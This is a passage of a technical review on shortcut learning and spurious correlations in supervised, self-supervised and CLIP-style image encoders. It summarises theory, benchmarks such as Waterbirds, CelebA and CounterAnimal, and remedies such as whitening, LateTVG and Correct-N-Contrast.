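Labels don't remove simplicity bias either. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, and neither number predicts it alone. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of cases.

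The shortcut provides a useful gradient from the start, so its influence on the network grows exponentially and dominates early. The network soon classifies most examples with confidence, which weakens the gradient that would teach it the correct rule. If examples where the shortcut fails are rare enough, accuracy on them approaches 0%, while accuracy on the rest approaches 100%. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

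With more exceptions, the network can recover. In an idealised version with one neuron, the correct rule eventually overtakes the shortcut, and it grows about four times as fast when 10% of the examples are exceptions as when 1% are. The full network also recovered in simulations when exceptions were common enough, with some neurons using the correct rule while others kept the shortcut.

More data can have a similar effect, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026). The paper treats supervised learning as the search for the shortest combined description of a model and its data. A complex feature makes the model longer to describe, so it shortens the combined description only if it predicts enough examples better than a simple shortcut does. Larger datasets can therefore move a network from the shortcut to the complex feature.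 But if the complex feature is an unreliable cue from the training environment, limiting the data can keep the network from learning it.

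## Spurious correlations in benchmarks for label-free training

Unlike the random bits and overlaid digits, cues in many real datasets correlate with the label. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show a waterbird against water or a landbird against land. In CelebA, where the usual task is to tell blond celebrities from the rest, only 6% of the blond ones are men. Background and gender are the spurious attributes, and a classifier that relies on them fails on waterbirds in a forest and on blond men. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of class and spurious attribute.

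### Two kinds of protection

A linear readout can fail on blond men for two reasons. The embedding may not record hair colour, or it may record hair colour while the readout relies on gender. An even spread of embeddings could plausibly help with the first problem. It seems to do little about the second, because the readout can still use either feature when the embedding records both.

Shi and colleagues separated the two problems by training two readouts on each frozen encoder, one on data with the spurious correlation and one on data without it. In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 next to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a plane. The encoders' training images always paired 0 with a car and 1 with a plane, while the test images paired digits and vehicles at random. The readout had to identify the vehicle, and chance accuracy was 50%.

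| Training of the encoder | Readout trained on unbiased data | Readout trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.8% | 50.3% |
| SimSiam (no negatives) | 87.8% | 52.2% |
| BYOL (no negatives) | 84.8% | 51.6% |
| Autoencoders, average of four | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| With labels | 51.5% | 50.7% |

The encoder trained with labels had lost information about the vehicle. The label-free encoders had kept it, but a readout trained on biased data ignored it and used the digit. Label-free training therefore preserved the useful feature but didn't stop the readout from relying on the shortcut. Uniformity doesn't seem to explain why the vehicle information survived, since SimSiam and BYOL, which have no negatives to push embeddings apart, did about as well as SimCLR.

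These encoders preserved information about the photograph much better than those in the earlier experiments with overlaid digits. One possible reason is that the digit sat beside the photograph, so random crops often left it out of a view and made it an unreliable cue. Another is that telling cars from planes is easier than recognising ten classes.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on coloured shapes. When colour fully determined shape in training, an unbiased readout recovered the shape from SimCLR's embeddings 87.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% for supervised training. When the correlation was weaker, supervised training did as well as the self-supervised methods.

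### Equal variance and the readout

Uniformity might still help a little with the second problem, because a linear readout favours features with high variance. Training usually penalises the squares of the readout's weights. If gender varies three times as widely in the embedding as hair colour, the readout can get the same effect from gender with a third of the weight and a ninth of the penalty.

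Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write this penalty as

$$
\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}
$$

where λₖ is the variance of the embeddings along direction k and vₖ is how strongly the readout's output depends on that direction, measured in standard deviations. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that every λₖ is 1, which removes the preference. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the spurious attribute.

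They also analyse a synthetic case with one intended feature, one spurious feature on a scale five times as large, and many noise features. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. When the noise features outnumber the examples and the dataset is large enough, their theorem gives the whitened readout a weight of about 0.97 on the intended feature and, after correcting for scale, about 0.02 on the spurious one.

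On real data, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature. Whitening removes a preference for high-variance features, so it helps only if the spurious feature has higher variance than the intended one.

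An even spread over a sphere has equal variance in every direction, so perfectly uniform embeddings are already white, and uniformity could in principle remove the same bias. But the readout normally uses the layer before the projection head, where the variance can remain concentrated in a few directions. Holstege and colleagues' main tests also used encoders trained with labels, so they don't show how much of this benefit contrastive training provides.

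### How augmentation can favour the spurious feature

In the theory of overlapping views, crops that show mostly lake can link a photograph of a landbird to one of a waterbird. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Views Can Be Deceiving* that common augmentations link images with the same spurious attribute more often than they link images of the same class.

To estimate the links, they trained linear classifiers on features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to tell pairs of groups apart. They then tested the classifiers on heavily augmented images. A high error rate suggests that augmentation makes the two groups hard to distinguish.

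| Dataset (class; spurious attribute) | Same attribute, different class | Same class, different attribute | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour; gender) | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit; colour) | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| MetaShift (cat or dog; indoors or outdoors) | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds (bird type; background) | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |

Augmented images were easier to confuse across classes than across attributes on every dataset, though only slightly on MetaShift. The measure is rough because the errors also depend on how well CLIP's features separate the groups before augmentation. Hamidieh and colleagues left colour distortion out of their pretraining but apparently included it in this measurement, which matters for CelebA because the label is a hair colour. Luthra and colleagues similarly note that an encoder trained on colour-augmented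 faces might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour.

Hamidieh and colleagues work out the consequences in a model with two classes, two attributes and four groups of equal size. Let ρ be the weight of links within a group, s the weight of links between groups that share only the attribute, c the weight of links between groups that share only the class, and γ the weight of links between groups that share neither. Under the spectral contrastive loss, the embedding has one coordinate for the attribute and one for the class. Up to a common scale, their variances are

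$$
A = \rho + s - c - \gamma, \qquad C = \rho - s + c - \gamma
$$

The attribute has the higher variance whenever s is greater than c. For example, if ρ = 0.60, s = 0.25, c = 0.11 and γ = 0.04, then A is 0.70 and C is 0.42. An encoder that could keep only one of these coordinates would keep the attribute.

When the encoder has room for both, the embedding still records the class, and the readout's errors depend on its training data. Suppose the labelled images contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The maximum-margin readout, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap, then gives these images a score of 1 for their correct class. It gives exceptions a score of (C − A)/(C + A) = −0.25, so it misclassifies all of them. If the labelled images include all four groups, a maximum-margin readout trained on them uses only the class coordinate and makes no errors.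 So in this model, augmentation causes errors on exceptions only when the encoder lacks room for the class or the labelled data are skewed.

### Accuracy on the worst group

Hamidieh and colleagues then pretrained encoders from random weights on five datasets with spurious correlations. The fifth, SpurCIFAR10, adds coloured lines to CIFAR-10 images, with line colour correlated with class. They trained the readouts on equal numbers of examples from each group, so the spurious correlation was absent from the readouts' training data. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

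| Dataset | SimCLR | SimSiam | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 82.1% / 76.7% | 81.9% / 77.5% | 91.9% / 81.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | 82.5% / 81.7% | 82.1% / 80.7% | 98.4% / 94.9% |
| MetaShift | 55.1% / 45.5% | 55.8% / 42.3% | 89.8% / 83.5% |
| SpurCIFAR10 | 69.3% / 36.5% | 75.0% / 43.4% | 89.9% / 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | 47.5% / 43.8% | 50.7% / 48.3% | 67.9% / 41.1% |

SpurCIFAR10 gives the clearest sign of models learning a spurious feature in place of the intended one. SimSiam classified 75.0% of images correctly on average but only 43.4% in the worst group. SimCLR's loss pushes embeddings apart, but the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy was about as wide, and its worst-group accuracy was lower than SimSiam's.

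The MetaShift and Waterbirds results are weaker evidence about shortcuts. Both tasks have two classes, so an average near 50% means that the label-free encoders had hardly learned to recognise the animals in any setting. The readout also affects measured accuracy, even when its training data are balanced. On CelebA, penalising the readout's weights raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5% with the same embeddings.

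### Resampling and LateTVG

A common remedy in supervised learning is to resample the training data so that the attribute no longer predicts the label. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this before pretraining SimSiam, using group labels that would normally be unavailable. They also tested their own method, LateTVG. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Pretraining | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | SpurCIFAR10 | Waterbirds |
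|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 77.5% | 80.7% | 42.3% | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| Groups matched to the validation set | 75.8% | 72.0% | 38.5% | 35.2% | 51.3% |
| Large groups cut down | 77.8% | 70.1% | 46.2% | 29.0% | 48.8% |
| Small groups repeated | 81.6% | 75.4% | 45.1% | 24.1% | 48.0% |
| LateTVG, average of five best settings | 81.8% | 77.2% | 60.3% | 54.6% | 51.9% |

Resampling helped in some cases and badly hurt performance in others. Breaking the correlation between line colour and class does not make line colour less useful for matching two views. Similarly, in the four-group model, the attribute has the higher variance even though all groups are the same size. Resampling also discards or repeats images. On SpurCIFAR10, shrinking the large groups lowered average accuracy from 75.0% to 53.1%. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) adds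 that filtering or reweighting examples can't guarantee reliable features when some spurious factors are unobserved.

LateTVG changes the positive pairs instead. It passes one view through the ordinary encoder and the other through a copy whose smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero. Training then pulls the two outputs together, so the encoder can't rely on anything that this pruning destroys. Hamidieh and colleagues expect pruning to affect examples from small groups most, which would raise the loss on those examples and give them more influence on training. Pretraining needs no class or group labels.

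The averages over the five best settings are more reliable than the headline results. For MetaShift, Hamidieh and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an average accuracy of 70.1%, which can't both come from the same model because a model's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its average. At the best settings, SimCLR's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.2% on CelebA but only from 36.5% to 40.4% on SpurCIFAR10.

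In another test, they replaced the object in each photograph with pieces of its surroundings, so that only a classifier relying on context could do well. A mild version of LateTVG reduced accuracy on these images from 58.1% to 52.1%, while accuracy on the originals fell only from 79.5% to 78.0%. This is better evidence that the method reduces reliance on context, because a generally weaker encoder would have lost more accuracy on the originals too.

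### Contrastive and supervised pretraining compared

Supervised pretraining had higher worst-group accuracy than label-free pretraining on four of Hamidieh and colleagues' five datasets, whereas Shi and colleagues found a large advantage for label-free training. The strength of the correlation may explain much of the difference. If every car appears with a zero, a supervised model can fit the labels without learning to recognize cars, but even a few exceptions make recognizing them useful. Hamidieh and colleagues' training sets contained such exceptions.

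Shi and colleagues' results on real images fit this explanation. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from several continents. Shi and colleagues also made versions of each dataset in which the hospital or region partly or fully predicted the label. All readouts in these experiments used a small amount of data from the new setting.

| Dataset and measure | Added correlation | SimCLR | With labels |
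|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | None (original data) | 92.7% | 86.8% |
| | Half | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| | Complete | 85.8% | 73.4% |
| FMoW, worst-group accuracy | None (original data) | 29.9% | 35.6% |
| | Half | 29.5% | 32.3% |
| | Complete | 26.3% | 25.7% |

Supervised training lost more accuracy as the correlation grew, but it stayed ahead on FMoW until the correlation was complete. Shi and colleagues also emphasise that its accuracy dropped more between familiar and new data. On the original FMoW data, its accuracy fell from about 73% to 36%, while SimCLR's fell from about 41% to 30%. This larger drop isn't a reason to prefer SimCLR, because the supervised encoder was more accurate on both familiar and new data.

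Results are also mixed for encoders pretrained on ImageNet. With readouts on Hamidieh and colleagues' datasets, SimCLR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 87.2%, the same as CLIP's, against 79.4% for supervised pretraining. But the supervised encoder did better on MetaShift (83.1% against 79.7%) and Waterbirds (84.3% against 78.8%). On those two datasets, the pretrained SimCLR encoder scored more than 30 points higher than the encoders trained from scratch, which supports the view that those encoders had mostly failed to learn the animals.

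Other comparisons test damaged images instead of misleading correlations. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) distorted brightness or shuffled parts of images. When only the later task's images were damaged, two supervised encoders lost about 40% of their accuracy and two MoCo-v2 encoders lost 33% and 36%. When the pretraining images were damaged, MoCo-v2 lost more than supervised training, averaging 28.0% against 6.7% on ImageNet-100. Much of this reversal came from interference between shuffling and random cropping, since shuffling after cropping restored most of MoCo-v2's accuracy.

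The same paper tests uniformity directly. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels, either adding or subtracting a small reward for uniformity, and then classified test images by their nearest neighbours in the embedding.

| Training | Clean images | Altered brightness | Pixels shuffled within patches | Patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 72.9% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
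| Reward for uniformity | 94.2% | 74.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Penalty for uniformity | 94.6% | 71.5% | 36.2% | 37.9% |

More uniform embeddings performed better on every kind of damaged image and almost as well on clean ones. This is the best evidence here that uniformity itself can make a classifier more robust. However, the result may not apply to Waterbirds or CelebA, because shuffling pixels removes information that a classifier needs, whereas a spurious background adds a cue that it shouldn't use.

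Comparisons of contrastive and supervised training from 2025 also gave mixed results. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) found that SimCLR's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell much faster than that of a supervised network trained with the same augmentations, in some cases from about 80% to 40%. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that the contrastive method MoCo-v3 lost less accuracy than supervised pretraining on images with small changes designed to cause errors, and that this advantage persisted with a linear readout.

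### Choosing the pairs

Choosing better pairs might remove a spurious attribute if uniformity alone doesn't. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) introduces a contrastive method that uses class labels but doesn't need labels for the spurious attribute.

The first step is to train an ordinary classifier, with early stopping or a strong weight penalty so that it doesn't memorise the exceptions to the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, such a classifier relies heavily on the background, so its predictions serve as guesses about the background. These guesses were right for 94.7% of Waterbirds images, and the equivalent guesses about gender were right for 84.0% of CelebA images.

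They then train a second network. For each anchor, the positives are examples of the same class for which the first classifier made a different prediction, and the negatives are examples of a different class for which it made the same prediction. For a waterbird on water, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water. The training objective combines the supervised contrastive loss on these pairs with an ordinary classification loss.

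When pairs are drawn at random by class alone, two waterbirds share a background about 90% of the time, while a waterbird and a landbird share one about 10% of the time, so the background helps the network distinguish positives from negatives. With the selected pairs and perfect guesses, positives never share the anchor's background and negatives always do. Encoding the background would push positives apart and pull negatives together, so leaving it out lowers the loss.

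Zhang and colleagues support the method with a bound. Within a class, the loss on the worst group exceeds the average loss by at most

$$
B\,C_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n}}
$$

Here the alignment loss is the largest average distance between the embeddings of two groups in the class. B limits the readout's weights, C₁ limits how quickly the loss changes, C₂ is the maximum loss, k is the number of groups in the class, and n is the size of the smallest one. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Bringing waterbirds on land closer to waterbirds on water narrows the possible gap. But with two groups, 100 images in the smaller one and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.54 times the maximum loss, so the bound is more useful for explaining the method than for guaranteeing its performance.

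These are worst-group accuracies for the full method and several alternatives. JTT (Just Train Twice) is the reweighting method mentioned earlier, and Group DRO uses the true group labels to minimise the worst group's loss.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
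| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 69.8% |

Correct-N-Contrast nearly matches Group DRO without the group labels that Group DRO uses. On Waterbirds, the improvement came with a drop in average accuracy, from 97.3% with ordinary training to 90.9%.

To find out where the protection came from, Zhang and colleagues kept the contrastive loss and changed only how they chose the pairs.

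| Choice of pairs | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives chosen by class only | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Negatives need only a different class | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Negatives need only the same prediction | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Full method | 88.5% | 88.8% |

All four versions push negatives apart on the same kind of sphere. With pairs chosen by class alone, the contrastive loss did no better on Waterbirds than ordinary training. The full method added 26 points there and 27 on CelebA. It also reduced the estimated information about the background in the Waterbirds embeddings from 0.48 to 0.002, while information about the class stayed at about 0.36. The protection therefore came from the choice of pairs, not from the spread. (The worst-group gain in *Perfectly Balanced* also relied on guessed groups.)

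The method depends on good guesses about the spurious attribute. On coloured MNIST, Zhang and colleagues started with the true colours and replaced some of them at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% with no replacements to 61.3% with a tenth replaced and 53.2% with a quarter. JTT's accuracy fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%. The problem is harder for label-free training, which can't select two waterbirds with different backgrounds as a positive pair because it has no class labels.

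## Image and text pairs: shortcuts in CLIP-style encoders

Captions can supply some of the information that label-free training lacks. Billions of images on the web already come with text that names something in the picture, so nobody has to label them. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million such image-text pairs, and many later models follow its design.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which place their embeddings on the same sphere. An image and its caption form the positive pair, and the other captions in the batch are the negatives. The loss also contrasts each caption with the images in the batch. In zero-shot classification, which requires no trained readout, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a flamingo" for each class and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

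### Captions as views

In image-text training, an image feature is useful only if it helps predict the caption. Random bits in the pixels don't help, because no caption refers to them, and a photograph's exact tint helps very little. Pairing images with captions therefore removes most of the low-level cues that two crops of one photograph share.

Training on captions also does little to make the encoder learn details that people rarely write down. If captions say "dog" whatever the breed, knowing the breed hardly helps to match a photograph to its caption. Uniformity doesn't make up for this, because the loss compares images with captions and never compares two images directly. If two photographs of dogs suit every caption equally well, giving them the same embedding doesn't increase the loss.

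A background can help an encoder match images to captions even if the captions never mention it. Suppose 5% of all photographs show snow, but 90% of those with "polar bear" in the caption do. A snowy photograph is then 18 times as likely as the average photograph to have "polar bear" in its caption, and one without snow is only about a tenth as likely. An encoder that recognised every polar bear would gain nothing from also using the snow, but snow is easier to recognise. Training on captions rewards predicting "polar bear" from snow, much as training on labels does, whereas label-free training doesn't.

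One photograph can also have several captions that mention different things. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, give the example of a harbour scene with two captions. Both mention boats and a car, but only one says the car is red and only the other mentions the street. They argue that an image encoder trained with InfoNCE keeps only what it needs for the current caption, so it can never hold everything the captions describe.

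Their experiment is better evidence than that theorem, which assumes that training discards whatever the current caption doesn't need. They acknowledge that nothing in the loss explicitly requires this. Training also matches the same photograph with each of its captions in turn, so an encoder that discarded the colour of the car would do worse whenever the "red" caption came up.

### The same number in image and caption

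Bleeker and colleagues gave each photograph in two standard collections, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, its own number. They overlaid the number on the image in handwritten MNIST digits and added it to the end of each of the image's five captions. They did this after augmentation, so augmentation could not remove the number. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a much smaller image–text model, from scratch.

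The test was to find the right captions for an image and the right image for a caption. The score adds up six success rates, for the top 1, 5 and 10 results in each direction, so a perfect score is 600. With numbers in the test data, both models scored perfectly. These are the scores without numbers in the test data:

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Numbers plus latent target decoding | Numbers plus implicit feature modification |
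|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned to match the numbers and essentially nothing else. CLIP started with useful features, but fine-tuning made it worse at the task.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations. When only the images or only the captions carried numbers, CLIP's score didn't fall and VSE++'s fell slightly at most, so the digits weren't hiding the pictures. When Bleeker and colleagues drew the numbers at random from a limited range, a wider range lowered scores more, as expected from the counting argument for random bits, and a constant number didn't lower CLIP's score.

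The test measures only which features affect the match between the two embeddings. A linear readout might still have found some of the lost features in CLIP's image encoder, so the results don't show that fine-tuning erased them.

The table includes two remedies. Latent target decoding trains a small decoder to predict, from the caption's embedding, the vector that a separate pretrained language model gives the same caption. The caption encoder then has to keep the caption's meaning as well as its number. Implicit feature modification is Robinson and colleagues' method of shifting the similarities to make the task harder. (Its runs had their own baselines, which differed from those in the table by ten points at most.)

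Implicit feature modification recovered about half of the score CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and a quarter on MS-COCO, but did nothing for VSE++. Perhaps it can help a model keep features it already has, but can't make a model learn them when a perfect cue is available from the start. Latent target decoding helped both models, although VSE++ still reached only a fifth of its normal score on MS-COCO. As with the digits on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, adding a reconstruction task helped the models capture features that they missed with the contrastive loss alone.

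### The case for CLIP

CLIP did far better than earlier models on many tests with changed images. One such test is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that researchers collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's original test set. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP also loses less on sketches, artistic renderings and household objects in unusual positions.

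More accurate models tend to do better on changed images too, so Fang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness:

$$
\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)
$$

Here β is the accuracy on the changed images expected from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

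Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of images in it, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. To isolate the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on these images and their text with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The CLIP model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models. They also pretrained an encoder with SimCLR on the images of YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs, then fine-tuned it on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This method used no language model and matched the accuracy of CLIP training.

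They conclude that the diversity of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that the contrastive loss contributes little or nothing. In their view, captions help indirectly, by making it practical to train on a much wider range of images. The evidence comes from fairly weak models; the best one trained on the Flickr text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the relative importance of loss, data and captions as an open question. It also noted that models trained with other image–text losses are robust, which makes it less likely that InfoNCE is essential.

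Part of CLIP's robustness also seems to depend on zero-shot classification. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how well models do on images that lack the usual spurious cues. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet on top of the frozen encoder significantly reduced CLIP's effective robustness. The embeddings hadn't changed, so the new classifier must have relied more on the spurious cues.

Using text to classify images has its own weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but significantly worse when a class name was ambiguous (such as "crane") or when the image contained writing. Backgrounds also affect zero-shot CLIP. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset when they were on water, but 70.1% when they were on land.

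### Animals on the wrong background

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, object that most of these tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and they built CounterAnimal to target CLIP's. They collected animal photographs from the wildlife-sighting site iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and compared one CLIP model's accuracy on each animal across backgrounds. They kept the 45 animals for which accuracy varied by more than five percentage points. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which the model did best went into the easy group (7,174 in all), and those with the background on which it did worst went into the hard group (5,926).

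That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table shows the results for some other models choosing among ImageNet's thousand class names. In names such as ViT-B/16, the letter after the hyphen is the size of the vision transformer, and the number is the width of its image patches in pixels.

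| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

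Every CLIP model did worse on the hard group, including those trained on different data from the model Wang and colleagues used to choose the photographs. The supervised models' accuracy generally dropped less. The fairest comparison is between the CLIP and supervised ViT-B/16 models that both score 85.0% on the easy group. On the hard group, the CLIP model scores 4.4 points lower than the supervised one. But the choice of photographs favours the supervised models, because a test built from a CLIP model's mistakes is likely to be harder for CLIP models, just as tests built from ImageNet models' mistakes are harder for ImageNet models.

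The drops may also have causes other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the object from its surroundings before classification, and the gaps of about 10% and 6% for two CLIP models hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a CLIP-style loss can lead to reliance on the background. In their model, the image and the caption both depend on one reliable feature and one spurious feature, and the spurious feature almost always agrees with the class. If the spurious feature is also strong enough, linear encoders learn to match it to the class name. For example, if the reliable feature has strength 1 and noise 1, and the spurious one has strength 2 and noise 0.5, then by their formula zero-shot classification gets at least about 66% of the images whose spurious feature disagrees with their class wrong.

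We can learn little about uniformity from the theorem, because it replaces InfoNCE with a simpler loss that depends on mismatched images and captions only through their average similarity. That average can be low even when the embeddings are spread unevenly, as in the example of points on a circle.

Their experiment used CLIP's actual loss. They fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models on nine classes of objects, each shown against a particular background colour in 80% of the images, then tested them with the colours reassigned. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss did not make the models meaningfully more robust than fine-tuning an ordinary classifier did, even when the captions named both the object and the background colour.

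### Separating the background from other causes of error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how often the background causes CLIP's errors. They group similar patches of an image, block the encoder's access to one group at a time, and record how much the image's similarity to the predicted class name falls. This gives a map of the regions that support the prediction. If the map overlaps mostly with the background, they count the error as background-driven.

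On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven. These errors affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

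The method probably underestimates the role of background. It shows which parts of the image support the wrong answer, but not the effect of something missing. If CLIP mistakes a polar bear on grass for another kind of bear, the map may highlight only the animal, even if CLIP would have identified it correctly on snow.

Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a benchmark with controlled backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. They altered each of the resulting 33,000 images in eleven further ways, including changes of scale and viewpoint, which brought the total to 396,000. The supplement to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), reports that people rated the editing 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the main object.

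Changing the background lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. The results below are for some of the 18 models tested. SigLIP2 belongs to a family of image–text models that judge each image–text pair separately instead of choosing among captions.

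| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, changed scale | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
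| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (378 pixels), DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but the background was responsible for about the same share of them. Changes of scale roughly doubled that share for most models. Agarwal and colleagues recommend smaller patches and better-curated training data. Smaller patches clearly helped the DataComp models, but among OpenAI's models, the one with larger patches had a slightly lower share on new backgrounds. Curation had a modest effect. Among CLIP ViT-L/14 models at the standard resolution, the share on new backgrounds was 15.7% with either of the two filtered datasets, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's data. COVAR doesn't include encoders trained without text, so it can't show whether captions make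 the problem better or worse.

### Traces of the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 frozen encoders retain cues that, unlike backgrounds, are often invisible to people, such as the strength of JPEG compression or the make of the camera. On ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on embeddings from the best image–text models identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least of this information.

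To test whether the encoders record which camera took a photograph, they masked 95% of each image, which removed nearly all trace of its subject, and trained a classifier on the encoder's output to identify the camera's maker from nine options. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Every image–text model scored above 20%, and some passed 30%, which no self-supervised model did.

Camera type also influenced which unmasked photographs had similar embeddings. These are the shares of an image's ten nearest neighbours that came from the same type of camera, smartphone or other:

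| Encoder | Training | Same type of camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image–text pairs | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image–text pairs | 59.0% |
| MoCo-v3 ViT-B | Contrastive, images only | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised, images only | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Labels | 53.1% |

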